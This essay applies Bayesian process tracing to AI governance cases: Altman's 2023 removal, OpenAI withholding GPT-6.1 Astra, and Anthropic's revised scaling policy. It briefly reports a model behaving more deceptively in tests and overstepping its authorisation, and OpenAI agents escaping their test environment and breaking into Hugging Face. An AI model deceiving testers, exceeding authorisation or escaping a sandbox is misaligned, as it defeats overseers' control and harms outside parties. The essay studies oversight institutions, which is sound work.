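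Some evidence matters mainly when it is missing. If a majority forced a decision through, its members almost certainly wrote to one another beforehand, say 99 per cent of the time, but directors also write to one another before 60 per cent of ordinary decisions. If the probability that the majority forced the decision starts at 50 per cent, finding such messages raises it only to 62 per cent, while a thorough search that finds none lowers it to 2 per cent. Process tracers call this a hoop test because an explanation must pass it to survive. A signed order from the controlling group matters mainly when it is found. If one exists in 20 per cent of the cases where control mattered and 1 per cent of the others, finding it raises the probability from 50 to 95 per cent, while failing to find it lowers it only to 45 per cent.

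The ratios are judgements, so the researcher should publish them and let others substitute their own. The conclusion in the example of the memo and the letter is weak, because a sceptic who halved both ratios would end up at 33 per cent instead of 67.

### OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board governed the whole company and had six members: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 16 November Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document removing Altman, and the board announced his removal the next day. According to Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Brockman was not part of the meeting, lost his position as chair and resigned as president the same day.

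The group controlled the board with four of its six votes. But perhaps any board that knew what these directors knew would have dismissed Altman, in which case the group's control did not affect the decision.

Most of what outsiders know about this comes from co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures of Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd in 2023 made it feasible. On the earlier board of nine, the four directors who voted to remove Altman would have been one vote short.

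A year of waiting for the right majority is what one would expect if control mattered, but it would be odd if the evidence against Altman had been enough to persuade any board. The wait seems about four times as likely if control mattered, which raises the probability that it did from 50 to 80 per cent.

The dates are some evidence against this. Hoffman and Zilis had left by the spring, leaving seven directors, so four votes were already a majority, but the group didn't act until November. In the meantime Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had given Sutskever screenshots about Altman's conduct, and an outside director, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting material. Sutskever compiled the material into a 52-page memo. If he had been waiting only for the majority, the delay is perhaps half as likely as it would be otherwise, so the probability drops to 67 per cent. But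 the new majority and the new material may both have been necessary, in which case control did matter.

Sutskever's testimony also needs some discounting. He gave it almost two years later, and his stake in OpenAI was worth about $5 billion the following month, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His stake and legal fees gave him reason to go easy on the company, but not to invent a year of waiting that makes him look calculating, so the discount on that point should be small.

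#### What the majority couldn't carry through

The four directors could dismiss Altman, name Murati as interim chief executive and replace her two days later with Emmett Shear, who used to run Twitch, but they couldn't make anyone work for Shear. On 20 November Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research lab. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Two days later Altman was back as chief executive.

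The evidence strongly suggests that the directors gave way because they expected to lose the company, rather than because they decided they had been wrong about Altman. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. Executives then told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman. Sutskever recalled that Toner said this could be consistent with the mission, and that he disagreed with her. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reported that at the trial in May 2026 he stood by his part in the removal and explained that he hadn't wanted OpenAI to be destroyed.

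That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Directors who had come to support Altman would have been unlikely to consider letting a rival run his company.

The reversal was partly a bargain, in which Altman and Brockman returned without board seats and D'Angelo kept his. The employees had named two people they wanted as directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, and got only Taylor, who became chair. Whether control mattered therefore depends on which outcome is measured. It probably changed the board's vote and certainly changed who sat on the board afterwards, but a week later it had made no difference to who ran OpenAI. Altman said much the same on a podcast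 in 2024. According to California Insider, Musk's lawyer played a clip of it at the trial in which Altman acknowledged that the board "had the legal ability to fire me" but said that it hadn't worked that way in practice.

#### Was the board right?

At the trial, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the firing "amateur city" and said nobody had made clear to him how Altman had lacked candour. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had relied on what Murati told him and hadn't checked it with the other people his memo named.

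The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's removal. OpenAI reported in its summary that the old board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without hearing from Altman, but within its broad discretion, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". If that is right, a different board could lawfully have kept him, which makes it more likely that control of the board affected the decision. But the people who commissioned the review had already taken Altman back, and a finding that he had to be removed would have been awkward for them. The reported finding was therefore almost as likely whether or not removal was required, so it is very weak evidence that control mattered.

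Defenders of the four directors argue that they were doing their job. David Schizer, a governance expert who testified for Musk's side, said that a board may properly fire a chief executive who isn't advancing the organisation's mission, according to Piedmont Exedra.

The evidence that the dispute was about AI safety, as people often describe it, is mixed. Taylor told reporters that the old board's concerns had not been about product safety or security (OODAloop, 2024). Toner, an AI safety researcher, testified that OpenAI's mission was "deeply related" to safety, according to Courthouse News, so she might have seen a chief executive who resisted oversight as a safety problem regardless of what he did to any one product. Musk's lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and misled others about whether it needed one. Sutskever's memo included that episode,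 but he admitted in 2025 that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. The case is good evidence about who could remove a chief executive, but rather poor evidence about how control affects decisions on models.

### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor. The Associated Press (2026) attributed the delay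 to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers.

None of them mentioned the Safety and Security Committee, the group of nonprofit directors that can halt a release. The committee may still have been decisive. The table lists what a researcher would look for under each explanation.

| Explanation | What it would leave behind |
|---|---|
| The committee stopped the release | a dated request for delay, and a staff or management plan to launch that was still alive when the request arrived |
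| Staff expected the committee to refuse | drafts or messages that discuss the committee's likely reaction before anybody decided |
| Managers would have withheld the model anyway | a recommendation against release, based on test results, with no reference to the committee |
| The delay was convenient | little work lost, other models ready to sell, and discussion of how the announcement would look |

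OpenAI's silence about the committee is weak evidence that the committee did nothing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, didn't mention the committee either, although overseeing releases is the committee's job. If OpenAI leaves the committee out nine times in ten when it has intervened, and always when it hasn't, silence would lower a 50 per cent probability that it intervened only to 47 per cent.

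Repeated reports are just as easy to overrate. CBS News, the Associated Press and CNBC all carried Jain's statement. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that managers acted on their own, and thinks the statement twice as likely if they did as if they didn't. The statement raises the probability that they did to 67 per cent. Counting it once for each outlet would raise it to 89 per cent, though the researcher would have learned nothing more.

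Even odds may be the wrong starting point. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had declined to discuss its record with reporters but had to answer questions about it at the Musk trial in May 2026. He testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. To turn this into starting odds, a researcher would need to know the total number of models OpenAI had delayed. If it was six, and the committee formally delayed two of them, the starting odds that the committee was decisive in another delay are 1 to 2, or a 33 per cent probability. A dated committee request that came before any staff recommendation to withhold might be ten times more likely if the committee was decisive than if it was not, which would raise the odds to 5 to 1, or 83 per cent.

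Commercial convenience may also have played a part. OpenAI had added two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson said that more were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Holding one back therefore hurt its business less than it sounds. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a few days after OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. But it also came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new model would have been welcome. The timing is about equally consistent with OpenAI being careful and with it wanting to look careful.

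The most useful document would show that the committee stopped the model even though it had passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds, since that would be hard to explain as the committee just applying staff policy. OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation agreements with two attorneys general explicitly allow such a refusal, as Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out.

The model's test results are a simpler explanation for the decision than Paul Christiano's arrival on the committee less than three weeks before the announcement. To give his presence much weight, a researcher would need evidence that he raised the matter.

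#### Critics of the committee

Not For Private Gain is a coalition of lawyers and campaigners who opposed OpenAI's original plan to reorganise. In September 2026, before the GPT-6.1 decision, it published a report on whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments to the attorneys general (Not For Private Gain, 2026). Of the twenty commitments it assessed, the coalition rated five as kept, eight as presumably kept, one as partly kept and three as potentially broken. For the other three, it was too early to tell or there was too little information.

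The coalition counted the commitment that the committee can halt releases among the five because of Kolter's testimony. The duties it listed as potentially breached included the company directors' duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions and the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources. It found no public sign that the committee had any dedicated staff, and the committee's members serve part-time. It also quoted Taylor's testimony that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a grantmaking organisation. The report noted that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. That complaint has probably lapsed, because Christiano, who only observes the company's board, appears to be such a director.

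The report's account of the summer's security incident suggests a decision that a researcher could reconstruct quite well. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations and advised that stopping it wasn't required. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The committee can have influenced that restart only if somebody had told it about the problem by then. This is a hoop test, and one dated email would settle it. The coalition asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the committee informed. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but that doesn't show whether the committee knew about the problem before the restart.

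The committee's defenders can cite the two formal delays, the absence of pushback, and the company's decision to give up a planned launch of GPT-6.1, which would have been less likely if the company were ignoring its overseers. The coalition called the committee's use of its powers encouraging but objected that nobody outside knew when or why it had used them.

#### The dismissed researchers' letter

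In early October Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, wrote to the committee and two other oversight groups. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the way the company had handled their dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside experts. They denied leaking a story about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that Balesni had worked with other companies on limiting such designs, in coordination with board members and executives. Wang, they said, had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's inbox that she had already asked IT to remove, and had reported it within minutes. They had also heard rumours about a board-level memo, which nobody had raised with them.

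They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors access like that of employees, to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for working with outsiders.

The letter doesn't mention GPT-6.1, so it can't show who withheld the model. It does bear on how much the committee learns, because frightened staff would tell it less. The three writers were also defending their reputations, and the accusations they answered were about how they handled information, not their objections to a model. Their dismissal is therefore about as likely whether or not OpenAI's managers listen to safety researchers, and it should hardly affect the odds for the GPT-6.1 decision. The committee's response to the letter would be better evidence. If it questioned managers about the dismissals or got the rules on outside contacts changed, there should be dated records.

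### Anthropic's commitment to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to hold back a model or stop training it if the necessary safeguards weren't ready. The third version, published in February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to do this regardless of what its competitors did.

Under the previous version, the chief executive and an executive called the responsible scaling officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust therefore had a right to give its opinion but could not vote on or veto the changes. Any power it had over the decision came through the directors it had chosen.

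Those directors were at most three of the six at the time, counting Liddell. Three votes can't pass a motion but can normally block one, because a tied motion fails. So if the three voted together and nobody had a casting vote, the policy could not have changed against their will. The blogger loops found that by October the chief executive could break such a tie. If he could already do so in February, the three directors could not have blocked the change.

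The Trust's appointees didn't control the board, so the episode can't be a case of a Trust-controlled board abandoning a safety commitment. At most, it could show how much effect the Trust's advice or blocking power had, and there are three main possibilities.

- The trustees agreed with the change. Notes of the consultation would record their reasons, and the draft might have altered to meet their suggestions.
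- They disagreed, and the board went ahead. Written objections would exist, and the trustees might have chosen their next director with the policy in mind.
- Nobody asked them until the executives had settled the text. The dates on the drafts would give this away.

A unanimous vote by the board would fit all three, since directors who think opposition is pointless also vote yes.

Later events are slightly more informative. The Trust's appointees became a majority in April, and a board that had been overruled in February could then have restored the commitment. It didn't, which counts a little against strong disagreement. But that majority lasted only weeks, a short time to reopen a policy the company had just rewritten. A ratio of about 0.8 seems generous.

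Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It replaced the promise to stop with other commitments, such as publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. Critics reply that a promise to stop matters most when stopping would put a company at a disadvantage, and that competition was always going to create that disadvantage. On that view, the Trust existed to handle this kind of decision.

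Both arguments are about whether the policy was wise, so neither helps much in determining whether a board controlled by the Trust would have kept the commitment. The trustees' written advice and the draft that the executives sent them would help more. The old policy required the company to consult the trustees but did not require it to publish what they said.

### What a reconstruction can't show

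Even a perfect reconstruction of these decisions would not give the average effect of control. People reconstruct decisions that made the news, and those are the ones where control was most likely to matter. Suppose a body makes 100 decisions, and control changes only the three that made the news. The average effect of control is 3 per cent, but a researcher who studied only those three would estimate 100 per cent.

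Process tracing also cannot detect threats that work without anyone using them. If OpenAI's engineers drop a feature because they assume the committee would refuse it, and nobody writes that down, the files look the same as if the engineers had lost interest. Every document then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay the same however many documents the researcher collects. Interviews may help, though people are often unsure afterwards why they dropped something.

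A company could fix part of this with little effort by having staff record, before each review, what they would propose if there were no committee and how they expect the committee to respond. The difference between that record and the actual proposal would show the effect of a successful threat, which otherwise leaves no trace, provided staff were willing to be honest in a document the committee might one day read.
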